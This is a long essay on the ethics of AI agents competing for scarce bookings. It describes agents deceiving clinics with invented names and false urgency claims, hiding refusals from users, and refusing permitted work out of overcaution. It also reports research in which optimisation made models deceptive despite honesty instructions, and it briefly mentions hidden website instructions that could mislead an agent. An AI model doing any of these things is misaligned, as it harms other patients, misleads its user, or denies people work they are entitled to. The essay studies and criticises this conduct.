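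The same reasoning applies to three bookings where the user needs one. A diner who keeps three tables until Saturday afternoon to suit her mood has a poor excuse. A patient who can't tell which of three clinics will treat her soonest has a better one, but it expires when she finds out. An agent could make this tactic less harmful than it is in human hands by cancelling the other two within seconds. (Whether an agent that refuses to overbook at all lets its user down is a separate question.)

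**Claiming urgency.** Sandel observes that most people will let someone with an urgent need go to the front of a queue. A false claim of urgency exploits that willingness. If a diner lies about a dying relative to get a table, the person she displaces loses only a dinner. But if an office gave earlier driving tests to nurses who had to visit patients at home, a learner who falsely claimed to be one of them could delay a nurse's work by months.

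Suppose that eight of the clinic's forty patients are urgent cases and that the nurse gives them priority for the ten appointments. If everyone is honest, all eight see a doctor. If eight of the others also claim to be urgent and the nurse can't tell the difference, sixteen people compete for the ten appointments, and on average three of the genuinely urgent patients miss out. If all forty claim to be urgent, an average of six genuinely urgent patients miss out.

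An agent might tell this kind of lie without the user asking it to. If a patient asks for the earliest possible appointment, her agent might describe a dull ache as severe pain because the form gives severe pain priority. That exaggeration takes an appointment from someone who may be sicker, and the patient may not know her agent made it. An agent that helps her describe the ache clearly, in a language she doesn't speak well, gives the nurse better information about her claim.

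## Whether an agent that refuses to compete unfairly betrays its user

Carla's agent got her an appointment by sending the clinic five requests under invented names. Suppose another patient, Ella, had an agent that could have done the same but declined, and she went without. Hers is a scrupulous agent, meaning one that pursues its user's goal but declines to compete unfairly. Ella might say that it let her down, and her complaint can be set out as an argument:

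1. An agent owes its user full effort towards a legitimate goal, such as seeing a doctor.
2. Rivals' agents use an unfair tactic that works.
3. Declining the tactic lowers the user's chance.
4. So an agent that declines it betrays its user.

Premises 2 and 3 show only that Ella lost something, and people often lose out without being betrayed. The charge of betrayal therefore depends mostly on premise 1.

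### What loyalty requires

The law has long dealt with people who act for others, such as brokers and estate agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, such an agent must act loyally for the benefit of her principal, the person she represents.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that this duty responds to the worry that agents will exploit their position. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and $450 but pays $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. This agent does betray its user, who loses $25 without knowing it so that a company can profit. Ella's agent didn't sell out her interests to anyone when it declined to cheat other patients.

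Loyalty also has limits. The American Law Institute's rules oblige an agent to follow her principal's instructions only if they are lawful. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) add in *Law-Following AI* that an agent's authority doesn't extend to anything the principal couldn't lawfully do herself. If a fan may not evade a ticket site's purchase limit, neither may an agent acting for her. Some lawful acts can't be delegated either, such as taking a driving test.

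All this is only an analogy for AI agents, which courts can't fine or imprison. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal actions, above all in high-stakes settings such as government. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when it expects the drawbacks of breaking it to outweigh the benefits. Such an agent would respect the British ban on automated searching for driving tests only while DVSA seemed likely to catch it, whereas a scrupulous agent would respect the ban regardless.

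The legal limits don't fully rebut Ella's argument, because a tactic can be unfair without being illegal. Riedl and Desai make an exception to loyalty only for actions that violate the law. Checking a restaurant's page five times a second may be legal, so Ella could restate premise 1 as a duty to make a full effort by every lawful means. Oregon Realtors, a trade body, tells estate agents that they needn't obey unethical instructions either. But guidance from a trade body doesn't explain why ethics should limit loyalty.

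### Whether acting for somebody else changes what is right

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) imagines a country called Badland, where people manipulate and harm one another whenever they benefit from it. In neighbouring Roland, people do the same things, but each acts as someone else's trustee and so feels virtuous. The victims are no better off in Roland. Applbaum asks how a professional can be obliged to do for a client what would be wrong to do for herself. Her promise to the client can't create that obligation, because a promise to wrong another person has no moral force.

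If it would be wrong for Ella to send requests under invented names, her agent can't owe it to her to send them. The same holds for a tactic that is lawful but unfair.

Lawyers have a well-known reply. A defence lawyer argues for her client even if she thinks he is guilty, and many people believe she would fail him if she did anything less. The court hears both sides, and a judge or jury decides. If lawyers judged their own clients first, some defendants would get no real defence. Applbaum calls this reasoning a division of moral labour, in which each person pursues a narrow aim and the institution takes everyone's interests into account. By analogy, Ella's agent should push as hard as it can for Ella and leave fairness to the clinic.

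This argument is partly right, in that Ella's agent shouldn't withhold an honest request because it guesses that other patients are sicker. It has almost no information about them, and nobody has asked it to decide who sees the doctor.

But even zealous lawyers may not bribe the judge, as AskPhilosophers points out. The clinic is in the judge's position here, and invented names deceive it. AskPhilosophers also says that a lawyer's zeal is harder to defend when it hurts an innocent third party, such as an elderly witness, instead of an opponent with her own lawyer. Many of the patients Ella would displace have no agent.

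Applbaum objects more generally that even if an institution works well when everyone in it fights for one side, it doesn't follow that each participant may use every tactic the institution allows. Rule-makers may have good reasons to allow something that is still wrong to do. For example, a restaurant may decide that policing fake accounts is too much trouble, but that doesn't make it right to open them.

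Premise 1 is therefore plausible only if it means that an agent owes its user full effort by fair means. It doesn't follow that an agent betrays its user by refusing to compete unfairly. Ella could still argue that a tactic stops being unfair once everyone else uses it.

### When other people's agents cheat

Ella often won't know whether other agents are competing unfairly, because the appointments would also be gone if forty honest patients had wanted them. Unfair tactics may not work, either. The investor whose agent checked Resy every 0.4 seconds got no table and temporarily lost his account. A user can also lose a booking she won by cheating. If a tactic raises her chance of getting a slot from 25% to 40%, it stops helping once the risk that the clinic discovers it and cancels the slot reaches 37.5%.

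Still, British resellers' tactics worked for years, so premises 2 and 3 will sometimes be true. Suppose the clinic draws lots for ten appointments among 40 patients and doesn't check identity. If the other 39 patients each send five requests, Ella's single request gives her about a 6% chance. If she also sends five, her chance returns to 25%, and each other patient's chance falls by only about half a percentage point.

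The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended a principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from others' restraint in a cooperative scheme owe them the same restraint. When all 39 are cheating, Ella doesn't benefit from anyone's restraint, so she owes them none. By sending five requests, she would only be taking back an equal share.

Now suppose that only five of the others cheat. Ella has about a 19% chance with one request and about 64% with five, which is far more than an equal share. About three-quarters of her gain would come at the expense of the 34 patients who sent one request each. She does owe those patients restraint, since the draw works as well as it does only because they haven't flooded it. So what she owes the others depends heavily on how many people are cheating, and an agent that can't see the other requests can't find that out.

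Liam Murphy argues that when some people don't do their part in helping others, the rest needn't make greater sacrifices than they would if everyone complied. This seems to excuse Ella from playing fair, since she loses 19 percentage points by doing so when 39 patients cheat, a loss she wouldn't face if they all complied. But Murphy's principle concerns the duty to help, and applying it to a duty not to deceive requires a further argument. If someone dumps rubbish in a park, their neighbours don't have to clear it up, but they aren't entitled to dump their own either. Even if everyone else cheated, Ella would still be lying to the clinic, whose only fault towards her is running the draw badly.

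Fair play can also support some tactics that look wrong to outsiders. Applbaum considers it the most promising defence of deception in adversarial roles, though only under strict conditions. Poker players may bluff because they have all chosen a game in which bluffing is part of the fun, but sick people haven't chosen to compete under rules that allow invented names.

Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, gives competitors more freedom. He thinks competition exempts people from some everyday norms because it benefits outsiders. Athletes might all prefer to train less, since their rivals' training mostly cancels out their own, but spectators enjoy a better race. Steroids create the same pressure to keep up, but they damage athletes' health. Heath therefore judges a competitive tactic by whether it promotes healthy competition.

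By this test, an agent that writes a clearer job application may be competing in a healthy way, because the employer learns more about the applicant. The clinic learns nothing useful from four extra requests, and its staff have to deal with patients who don't exist. In a later book, quoted in the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *Book Reviews*, Heath adds that where the explicit rules fall short, competitors "should respect the spirit of these rules". Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, doubts that competition has a separate morality and argues that ordinary moral norms allow for competition. Heath and Baily disagree about why people may compete, but neither view gives Ella's agent a reason to use invented names.

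### Two agents and one appointment

A smaller example shows what scruple costs. Ella and Frank both want the clinic's last appointment, which is worth 100 points to each of them. The clinic draws lots and doesn't check identity. Each agent can send one honest request or three requests, two of them under invented names. Sending three costs the user 10 points in effort and risk. The table gives each patient's average result (all the numbers are invented):

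| | Frank's agent sends one | Frank's agent sends three |
|---|---|---|
| **Ella's agent sends one** | Ella 50, Frank 50 | Ella 25, Frank 65 |
| **Ella's agent sends three** | Ella 65, Frank 25 | Ella 40, Frank 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Frank's agent does, Ella gets 15 points more if hers sends three requests, and the same is true for Frank. But if both agents send three, each patient ends up with 40 points instead of 50. A promise from Frank wouldn't help, because both would still do better by cheating.

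Suppose instead that both patients would feel bad about beating someone who had played fair, and that this lowers their score by 20 points. Someone who cheats an honest rival now gets 45 points instead of 65, and the other results stay the same. This is an assurance game, in which each patient does best by doing what the other does. If Frank's agent sends one request, Ella gets 50 points if hers also sends one and 45 if it sends three. If Frank's sends three, she gets 25 points if hers sends one and 40 if it sends three. She should play fair if she is more than 75% sure that Frank will, so a credible promise from him could be enough to persuade her.

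The clinic can also change the agents' incentives. If checking names raises the expected loss for sending three requests from 10 points to more than 25, sending one becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the clinic can catch a lone cheat more easily than one of many, its checks could turn the dilemma into an assurance game, even among patients with no conscience.

So premise 3 is true in the prisoner's dilemma. Ella's scrupulous agent gives her a lower chance than an unscrupulous one would, whatever Frank's agent does. But before either of them knew which agent the other had, both would have agreed to a rule that made all agents scrupulous.

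Ella can't choose Frank's agent, but a developer that supplies both of them can. Suppose every other developer's agent sends three requests. If this developer's agent sends one, its user gets 50 points against a rival with the same agent and 25 against anyone else. If it sends three, its user gets 40 in either case. Sending one is therefore better for the developer's users on average when more than 60% of their rivals also use its agent. Below that share they do worse, so a small developer is more tempted than a large one to let its agent send three.

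### Telling the user

Whether an agent betrays its user also depends on how it refuses. If Ella's agent tells her on Monday that it won't send requests under invented names, she can ring the clinic herself on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If each call has a 20% chance of getting her an appointment, she has a 49% chance overall. She loses that chance if the agent instead stops trying without telling her and reports on Thursday that nothing was available. In the example with Frank, declining to send the false requests lowered her chance by 25 percentage points, so the agent's silence could reduce her chance more than its refusal did.

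An agent that secretly holds back betrays its user, even when the tactic it avoids is unfair. Ella relied on her agent, perhaps paid for it, and didn't look for help elsewhere because she thought it was doing its best. Because the agent hid its choice, she also couldn't point out a mistake, for example that the clinic lets a patient submit a second request for her child.

The legal rules for human agents support this distinction. According to the American Law Institute, an agent may renounce her authority, but this takes effect only when the principal has notice of it. If the principal consents, an agent may also do some things that would otherwise breach her duty of loyalty, provided she has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. A developer could meet a similar standard by telling people which tactics its agent won't use before they sign up, and by having the agent repeat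 this when it matters. A general warning in the terms of service would do little for a patient who learns of these limits only when the agent is already trying to book an appointment.

A user who hears about the refusal can switch to a less scrupulous agent, and the clinic may then receive the false requests anyway. Applbaum discusses the excuse that if one person doesn't do something wrong, somebody else will, and thinks it justifies little even when it is true. An agent is responsible for declining to cheat, but it doesn't have to deceive its user to stop her from cheating.

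### Scruple and overcaution

An agent can also refuse too much. Riedl and Desai imagine one that has to buy a phonograph for less than $500. It finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive one because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, and its training has made it favour such causes. They think this may be a breach of loyalty, since the developer has put its own values ahead of the user's interests.

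The phonograph buyer has a better complaint than Ella because the buyer could fairly have bought the cheaper phonograph herself, whereas Ella could not fairly have invented patients. An agent that refuses to do something its user may fairly do is overcautious rather than scrupulous.

An agent that is too cautious about competing for scarce goods can harm its user without making access fairer. Suppose a restaurant's site allows automated checking once a minute, but an agent refuses to check more than once an hour because frequent checking sounds aggressive. If a cancelled table lasts ten minutes on average before someone else books it, and is equally likely to be booked at any moment while it remains available, an agent that checks every minute will catch about 95% of such tables and one that checks every hour about 17%. The user of the slower agent will probably lose the table to someone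 with no better claim to it, and the refusal protects no one from unfairness.

Overbooking is a harder case because it can be fair or unfair, depending on how the agent does it. If clinics allow several bookings, an agent that refuses on principle to make more than one fails a patient who can't yet tell which clinic will treat her soonest. But an agent that refuses to hold three restaurant tables for an undecided diner is being fair to other diners.

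An agent should normally go ahead unless it can name the rule it would break or the person it would treat unfairly. Sometimes this will be unclear, as when a very fast agent competes in the clinic's 8 a.m. release. The agent could then ask the clinic, or send its one honest request on time and leave any rule change to the clinic. One patient's agent can't know how fast would be fair, so it would be odd to expect it to slow down on its own.

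### When richer users buy agents with fewer scruples

The most serious remaining objection is about inequality. Developers might give everybody a scrupulous agent by default, while richer people pay for one that will do whatever works. Poorer users would then be the ones who most often miss out on scarce goods because their agents compete fairly.

Something like this is already possible. Riedl and Desai note that people can run AI models that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, but they usually need suitable hardware and the skill to set them up. The difference is less clear among the consumer agents of late 2026, since users can configure even the free ones, Muse and Instinct, to solve CAPTCHAs.

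If such a market did develop, one response would be to give poorer users unscrupulous agents too. *Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients* makes a similar proposal about doctors who deceive insurers to get their patients treated. If only well-connected patients can find a doctor who will lie for them, the others become second-class patients. The paper considers two ways to avoid this, having no doctor lie or having doctors lie for everyone who needs it, and favors the second.

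For appointments, the second remedy has a cost that falls on people outside the bargain. Suppose forty patients enter a draw for ten appointments. Ten are richer people with agents, 20 are poorer people with agents, and ten have no agent. An unscrupulous agent sends three requests, and everyone else sends one:

| Who sends three requests | Richer users' chance | Poorer users' chance | Chance without an agent |
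|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Richer users only | about 46% | about 18% | about 18% |
| Everyone with an agent | about 30% | about 30% | about 11% |

If the poorer users' agents also cheat, those users' chance rises from 18% to 30%, but the chance for people without an agent, who may well be the worst off, falls from 18% to 11%. If everyone had an agent and all the agents cheated, each patient's chance would return to 25%, and the clinic would have 120 requests to sort through instead of 40. An insurer can find the money to pay for more treatment, but lying to a clinic with ten appointments doesn't enable it to treat an eleventh patient.

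Poorer users would still be right to object to the second row of the table. They are worse off than they would be if their own agents cheated, and it isn't enough to tell them that somebody else would then suffer. Their complaint is against the people who cheat, the companies that sell the tools for it, and the clinic if it could cheaply stop the cheating. A scrupulous agent can support its user's complaint by reporting that a draw seems to be flooded with entries. It can also do everything fair to help her, such as entering her in draws at several clinics.

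This reply becomes weaker the longer clinics and developers do nothing about flooding. If flooding becomes normal, poorer users who play fair will keep losing to people who don't. Loyalty still wouldn't require their agents to cheat, but it would be hard to blame the users for wanting them to.

### An urgent appointment

Suppose Ella has found a lump, and her family doctor has told her to see a specialist within two weeks. The clinic's online form gives early appointments only to patients who tick "severe pain", and everyone else waits eight weeks. Ella isn't in pain, but if her agent ticks the box, she can see the specialist tomorrow.

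Tavaglione's argument for doctors who lie concerns a similar case. He describes four tactics, from mildest to most serious: choosing the most favourable of several true descriptions, exaggerating how ill the patient is, changing the diagnosis, and reporting symptoms the patient doesn't have. He defends even the last two when a health system unjustly denies a patient treatment she needs. He argues that a doctor's main duty is to help her patients, and that people in an unjust system shouldn't be judged by rules designed for a just one.

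Some doctors seem to share the intuition, at least when the stakes are high. KevinMD's *Doctors sometimes lie to their patients. Is it ever OK?* (2018) cites a survey in which 58% said they would deceive a payer to get a patient coronary bypass surgery, compared with 35% for a screening mammogram and 2.5% for a cosmetic nose operation. These answers show how doctors weigh loyalty against honesty, but they don't establish whether the doctors are right.

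Other ethicists disagreed with a version of the argument that Tavaglione published with Samia Hurst, warning that if too many doctors lied, patients would find it harder to get the care they need, according to Advisory Board's *Should doctors lie to insurers on behalf of patients?* (2013). *A Defense of Physicians' Gatekeeping Role* argues that doctors should have a duty to society as well as to the patient in front of them. Tavaglione answers the worry about sicker patients by arguing that doctors can coordinate. If one doctor has lied to get a patient into intensive care and a colleague's patient needs the bed more, they can move the first patient out.

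Ella's agent is in a much worse position to make this argument than her doctor. It hasn't examined her, can't find out who would lose tomorrow's appointment, and can't give the appointment back if that person turns out to be sicker. It also can't treat Ella as an exception, because the same software will receive similar requests from many other people. Suppose 100 users who aren't in severe pain ask their agents to tick "severe pain", and 20 of them are as urgent as the patients the box is meant for. If the software ticks the box for all 100, 80 people who should have waited will move ahead, and each of them may delay someone who is in severe pain.

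The agent should therefore leave the box empty, but it should still work hard to get Ella an earlier appointment. It can use Tavaglione's mildest tactic, which is to choose the true description that best conveys the urgency, and put the lump and the two-week deadline at the top of the form. It can also ask the family doctor's office to ring the specialist, apply to every other clinic within reach, and watch for cancellations wherever the rules allow. An agent that only filed the routine request and waited eight weeks would fail Ella badly, even if it had been honest.

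It should also tell her immediately that it won't tick the box, and why. She can then ring the clinic and explain, which may well work, since a receptionist can make an exception the form doesn't allow. If nobody listens, she may decide to tick the box herself. Many people would forgive her, because she knows what her doctor said and has few other ways to be heard, although another patient who is in pain might wait longer because of it. If she doesn't tick it and waits the full eight weeks, the delay could harm her, and she could rightly be angry with a clinic whose form had no place for what was wrong with her.

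## How much restraint agents show under competition

The example assumes that Ella's agent refuses to invent patients. Whether a real agent would refuse depends on how its developer trained it and on the limits built around it. Developers publish some of these limits, and most of the published ones protect the agent's own user.

### Whom the published rules protect

According to Meta, a second agent called Sentinel runs on the same cloud machine as Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that Muse's security agent checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted. Axios reported that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, and that a permission can cover a single task, service or period.

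These checks would stop Muse from spending Ella's money without her consent. But if she gave it access to the booking site and told it to send the clinic five requests, those requests would pass a check against her permissions. The other patients couldn't block them, because Muse doesn't rely on any permissions from those patients. Meta's launch post describes help with selling a car for more or lowering a bill, but doesn't mention queues or scarce goods.

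Sentinel could still help those other patients, because every request passes through it. It could, for example, count how often Muse loads a clinic's page or block a second request under a different name.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It centres on a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill gaps in its instructions while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which would rule out choosing a more expensive seller because of a deal with the developer.

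Controlling side effects is a less useful goal when goods are scarce. Five false requests lower other patients' chances, but even one honest request takes an appointment from somebody else if it succeeds. An agent that avoided every such loss could never book anything scarce. It needs a rule about which methods are fair, such as one request per patient, and that rule usually comes from the website.

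In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that a third party could mislead an agent, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in a website. An agent that has learned to distrust such text must still recognise "one request per patient" as a condition the clinic sets for offering appointments, whereas a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails gives the agent a new task. In the same version, OpenAI instructs the assistant to ask clarifying questions where an action depends on what the user wants. Ella's agent could ask which doctors she will accept, but she can't give it permission to exceed the clinic's limit.

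In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith of Anthropic hope to help AI models "embody the best in humanity". Decent people could share that hope and still disagree about whether an agent may check a restaurant's page every second. Anthropic lets anyone use the constitution without asking permission, so a smaller developer could adopt it for its own agents. This could help, because a scrupulous agent may benefit its users only when most of their rivals have one too. But adopting the constitution doesn't by itself make a developer's models follow it.

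In Britain, Meta changed Muse's terms before the November launch, after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. Under the new terms, Meta must use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, although Muse may not complete actions as intended, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Meta makes this promise to the user, so it might help someone whose agent carelessly booked the wrong day, but it gives no remedy to a patient who lost an appointment to Muse. It also doesn't oblige Muse to get every booking a user wants.

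Despite the new terms, the regulator's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA now had to examine "how Muse actually works in practice", according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Britain's financial regulator said Meta had turned down a joint test before the launch, while Meta said it had engaged constructively with the relevant regulators. According to Media Drum World, Reuters also found that Meta staff had raised concerns about Muse's performance. In one case, Muse sent a message containing random bank account balances. That sounds like a malfunction rather than a lack of restraint, but a fairness test would need to catch malfunctions too, since an agent can submit a request twice by mistake.

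### Safeguards that slow an agent down

Some safeguards cost the user scarce goods without making the competition fairer. Muse's wait for approval before every purchase is one of them. Suppose a fan wants a returned concert ticket, and such tickets last either 90 seconds or ten minutes on average before somebody else buys them, and are equally likely to go at any moment while they remain available. If Muse finds one as soon as it appears, the chance that it is still there when she approves is:

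| Time she takes to approve | Tickets lasting 90 seconds on average | Tickets lasting 10 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 89% | 98% |
| 1 minute | 51% | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 4% | 61% |

The delay does nothing for fairness, because the ticket simply goes to the next buyer, who may have a less cautious agent.

The delay may not apply to free goods. For tasks other than purchases, Meta lets users decide whether Muse must ask each time before acting. If Meta doesn't count a free clinic appointment as a purchase, a patient could give Muse permission the night before, and Muse could book one at the 8 a.m. release without waiting for approval.

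A spending limit could give ticket buyers similar freedom. In a trial by Britain's financial regulator, an AI agent bought nine mini pizzas under an arrangement with Lloyds Bank that capped its spending per transaction and per month. A fan could similarly let an agent spend up to £80 on one ticket, so she would lose at most £80 if she no longer wanted it.

An agent that asked for approval more often wouldn't necessarily give its user more control. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start to do so reflexively. If Muse asks only before the final purchase, it has already done all its checking by then, so a user could approve a dinner booking without learning that her agent had loaded the restaurant's page 9,000 times in an hour.

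One of Muse's security rules may limit unfair competition by accident. When a user connects her email, Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links. Many sites email a code to confirm a new account, so Muse couldn't confirm extra accounts through its user's inbox unless she entered the codes herself. The same rule would slow an honest patient if the clinic emailed a code to confirm her only request.

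### What happens when training rewards winning

An agent with good written rules may still learn to break them if its developer trains it to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this in three simulated settings where language models had to win over an audience. They optimised the models for sales, votes or engagement, then measured what else changed.

| Setting | Gain from optimisation | What increased with it |
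|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The last column shows how much the bad behaviour grew, not how common it became. For example, if 2% of the social media posts had contained disinformation at first, an increase of 188.6% would bring the share to about 5.8%.

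El and Zou found deception even when they explicitly told the models to stay truthful, and they weren't trying to make the models deceptive. An instruction to be honest is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be honest, at least if its developer has since optimised it for results.

El and Zou changed the models by optimising them, so their result is better evidence of how successive versions of an agent could change as developers compete for customers. It doesn't show that an agent already on sale, with no further training, would become less scrupulous when it sees that appointments are running out.

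It also applies more directly to jobs and rented homes than to booking pages, because applicants have to persuade an employer or landlord. If a company tuned an application-writing tool to win interviews, the tool might learn to overstate its users' experience. A booking form leaves less room for persuasion, although an agent could still exaggerate by ticking a box marked "severe pain".

A similar process could still teach an agent to enter a draw many times. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a simulated clinic where forty patients enter a draw for ten appointments and nobody checks for duplicate names. At first the agent sends one request in 95% of its attempts, with a 25% chance of success, and five requests in the other 5%, with a 74% chance. The developer keeps the successful attempts and trains the agent to imitate them.

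Attempts with five requests were only 5% of all attempts but make up about 13.5% of the successes. If the agent now sends five requests 13.5% of the time and the developer repeats the process, that share reaches 58% after three rounds and about 80% after four, even though nobody has told the agent to cheat.

The developer could prevent this by counting any attempt with an invented name as a failure, but only if the simulated clinic records the names. Training an agent to persist after setbacks, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, creates a related risk. The agent may treat a clinic's refusal of a second request as a setback and try to get round it with another email address. Such training would need to include cases where the agent should stop and tell the user.

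### How to measure what restraint costs

Some of the 6.3% gain in sales may have come from truthful pitches that were clearer or better targeted, so the gain doesn't show how many sales a model would lose by staying honest. To measure that loss, researchers could optimise a second model in the same way but penalise it for deception. If the first model sold 106.3 items for every 100 that the original sold, and the second sold 104, honesty would have reduced sales by 2.3 items.

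The same approach would work for bookings. Researchers could build a copy of a clinic's website, because an experiment at a real clinic would take appointments from patients. They could then run one agent under two sets of rules, one requiring it to obey the clinic's limits and the other telling it only to get an appointment. Comparing two companies' products would be less informative, because the more restrained agent might also be faster or better at filling in forms.

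The researchers would record how often each version checked the page, how many names it used, whether it falsely claimed urgency and whether it told its user what it had done. They would also have to vary how rival agents behave, because one honest request is much less likely to succeed when everyone else sends five. If the true success rates were 25% for the restrained version and 40% for the other, about 150 attempts with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

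A test that ended with the first booking would make aggression look too attractive, since a user may need the same account again. The investor whose agent polled Resy lost his for a while. Suppose a diner tries for one hard-to-get table each month for a year. A restrained agent gets her a table 25% of the time, so she can expect three. An aggressive agent succeeds 40% of the time, but each month there is some risk that the site will close her account for good after that month's attempt:

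| Monthly risk of losing the account | Tables expected in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| 5% | 3.7 |
| 9% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 |

The aggressive agent stops being worthwhile at a monthly risk of about 9%, compared with 37.5% when the only penalty is losing the booking. Its user would lose even more if she also used the account for ordinary bookings.

The developer decides how the agent behaves, but the account belongs to the user. On 20 September 2026, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that those conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. Amazon complained about how Muse identified itself and handled passwords, not about unfair competition for scarce goods.

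Still, the case shows how a site can turn away all of an agent's users at once. If a clinic did this because a few patients' agents were flooding its draw with requests, patients whose agents had sent one honest request would lose their agents' help too. A single user has little reason to consider that harm, but the agent's developer does. Meta also has a reason to avoid annoying businesses, because it wants them to work with Muse. According to LBC, British companies including Sainsbury's, easyJet and Trainline have signed deals with Meta.

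### Whether customers would choose restraint

In El and Zou's simulations, sales rose as the marketing became more deceptive, so any resistance to the deception didn't cancel out the gain. Users of a booking agent have even less reason to object to deception than shoppers, who may end up with a bad product if they believe a false advertisement. When the agent invents patients, its user gets the appointment and someone else goes without.

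Users may also fail to notice restraint. Ella sees only that she has no appointment, and the participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker model cost them money. Muse keeps a full record of its actions, so a patient could look for the tactics it declined to use, if it recorded them, but few people are likely to read that record after a failed booking.

A company could find out whether customers value restraint by offering new subscribers two agents. One would obey every site's limits and succeed in 25% of attempts at hard-to-get tables, while the other would ignore the limits and succeed in 40%. By varying the prices, the company could see how much more people would pay for either. Real subscriptions would be better evidence than a survey, in which it costs nothing to prefer the fair agent. (The company could run the trial with simulated bookings, and tell subscribers afterwards,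 to avoid taking tables from other diners.)

Some people would choose the restrained agent only to protect their accounts. To distinguish them from those who care about fairness, the company could promise half the subscribers that no site would suspend them. It could also tell some subscribers that most other diners' agents obey the limits, and tell others that most don't. If many more people chose restraint when told that most agents obey, they would be behaving like players in an assurance game, willing to play fair as long as others do. A developer could then attract customers by showing them how many other people's agents follow the same rules.

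## Website bans, paid licences and the identification of agents

An agent can't help its user on a website that blocks it, even if it obeys every rule. Suppose forty patients with equally good agents want the clinic's ten appointments, but the clinic admits only one developer's agent, which twenty of them use. Each of those twenty has a 50% chance of getting an appointment. The other twenty get none because they have to book by hand while competing with software, and paying for a stronger model wouldn't help them.

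Several companies made choices of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Most of what they offer isn't scarce, but a clinic or restaurant could use the same policies and tools.

### Who blocks agents, and for what reason

| Company | Policy | Date | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse | 20 September 2026 | Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details |
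| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts | By October 2026 | Security |
| Delta | Doesn't let agents book flights | By October 2026 | None reported |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licence | By October 2026 | None reported |
| United | Bars unauthorised agents from booking flights | 11 November 2026 | Security and federal rules |

Amazon blocked Muse after Meta declined to remove the store from it, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. The information on the policies of Yelp, Delta and the two banks comes from Infobae, which relays reporting by The Verge.

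United warned that an agent with a customer's login could make unintended purchases or spend the customer's frequent-flyer miles, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Passengers must also confirm in person that their luggage contains no banned substances, so an agent that checked them in could break federal rules. United's ban also covers travel agencies and price-comparison sites. Customers may still search for flights with AI, but a person must make the final booking, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026).

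The London restaurateurs who went back to the telephone wanted to protect people who book by hand from faster competitors, but none of these companies is reported to have given that reason. A company that blocks agents for security reasons could admit them, however fast they are, once it finds a safe way to share logins and payments.

Some companies also want to deal with their customers directly. The day before the ban, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman", according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United also wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated flight searches.

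Amazon has a similar interest, because it earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a similar shopping agent. Perplexity argues that advertising is the real motive, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertisements. Amazon denies this, and its lawyers said the company's reputation would suffer when customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery, according to Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026).

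Amazon objects to only some shopping agents. Its own Buy for Me feature buys products on other brands' sites, although it identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026).

### Deals that let some agents in

Other companies have welcomed agents. Meta has agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites. Shopify's chief executive announced that Muse would be able to check out at all Shopify stores, according to the Los Angeles Times. Southwest lets ChatGPT users see its flights and reach its website from the app, and the travel companies Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

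What an agent can do for its user therefore depends partly on its developer's deals. An agent's price is a poor guide to those deals, since Muse has several and offers a free plan. The developer's size may matter more. If a site charged every developer $1 million a year for a licence, a developer with ten million users would pay 10 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay $100 per user. Someone who runs an open-source agent on her own computer has no company to negotiate for her.

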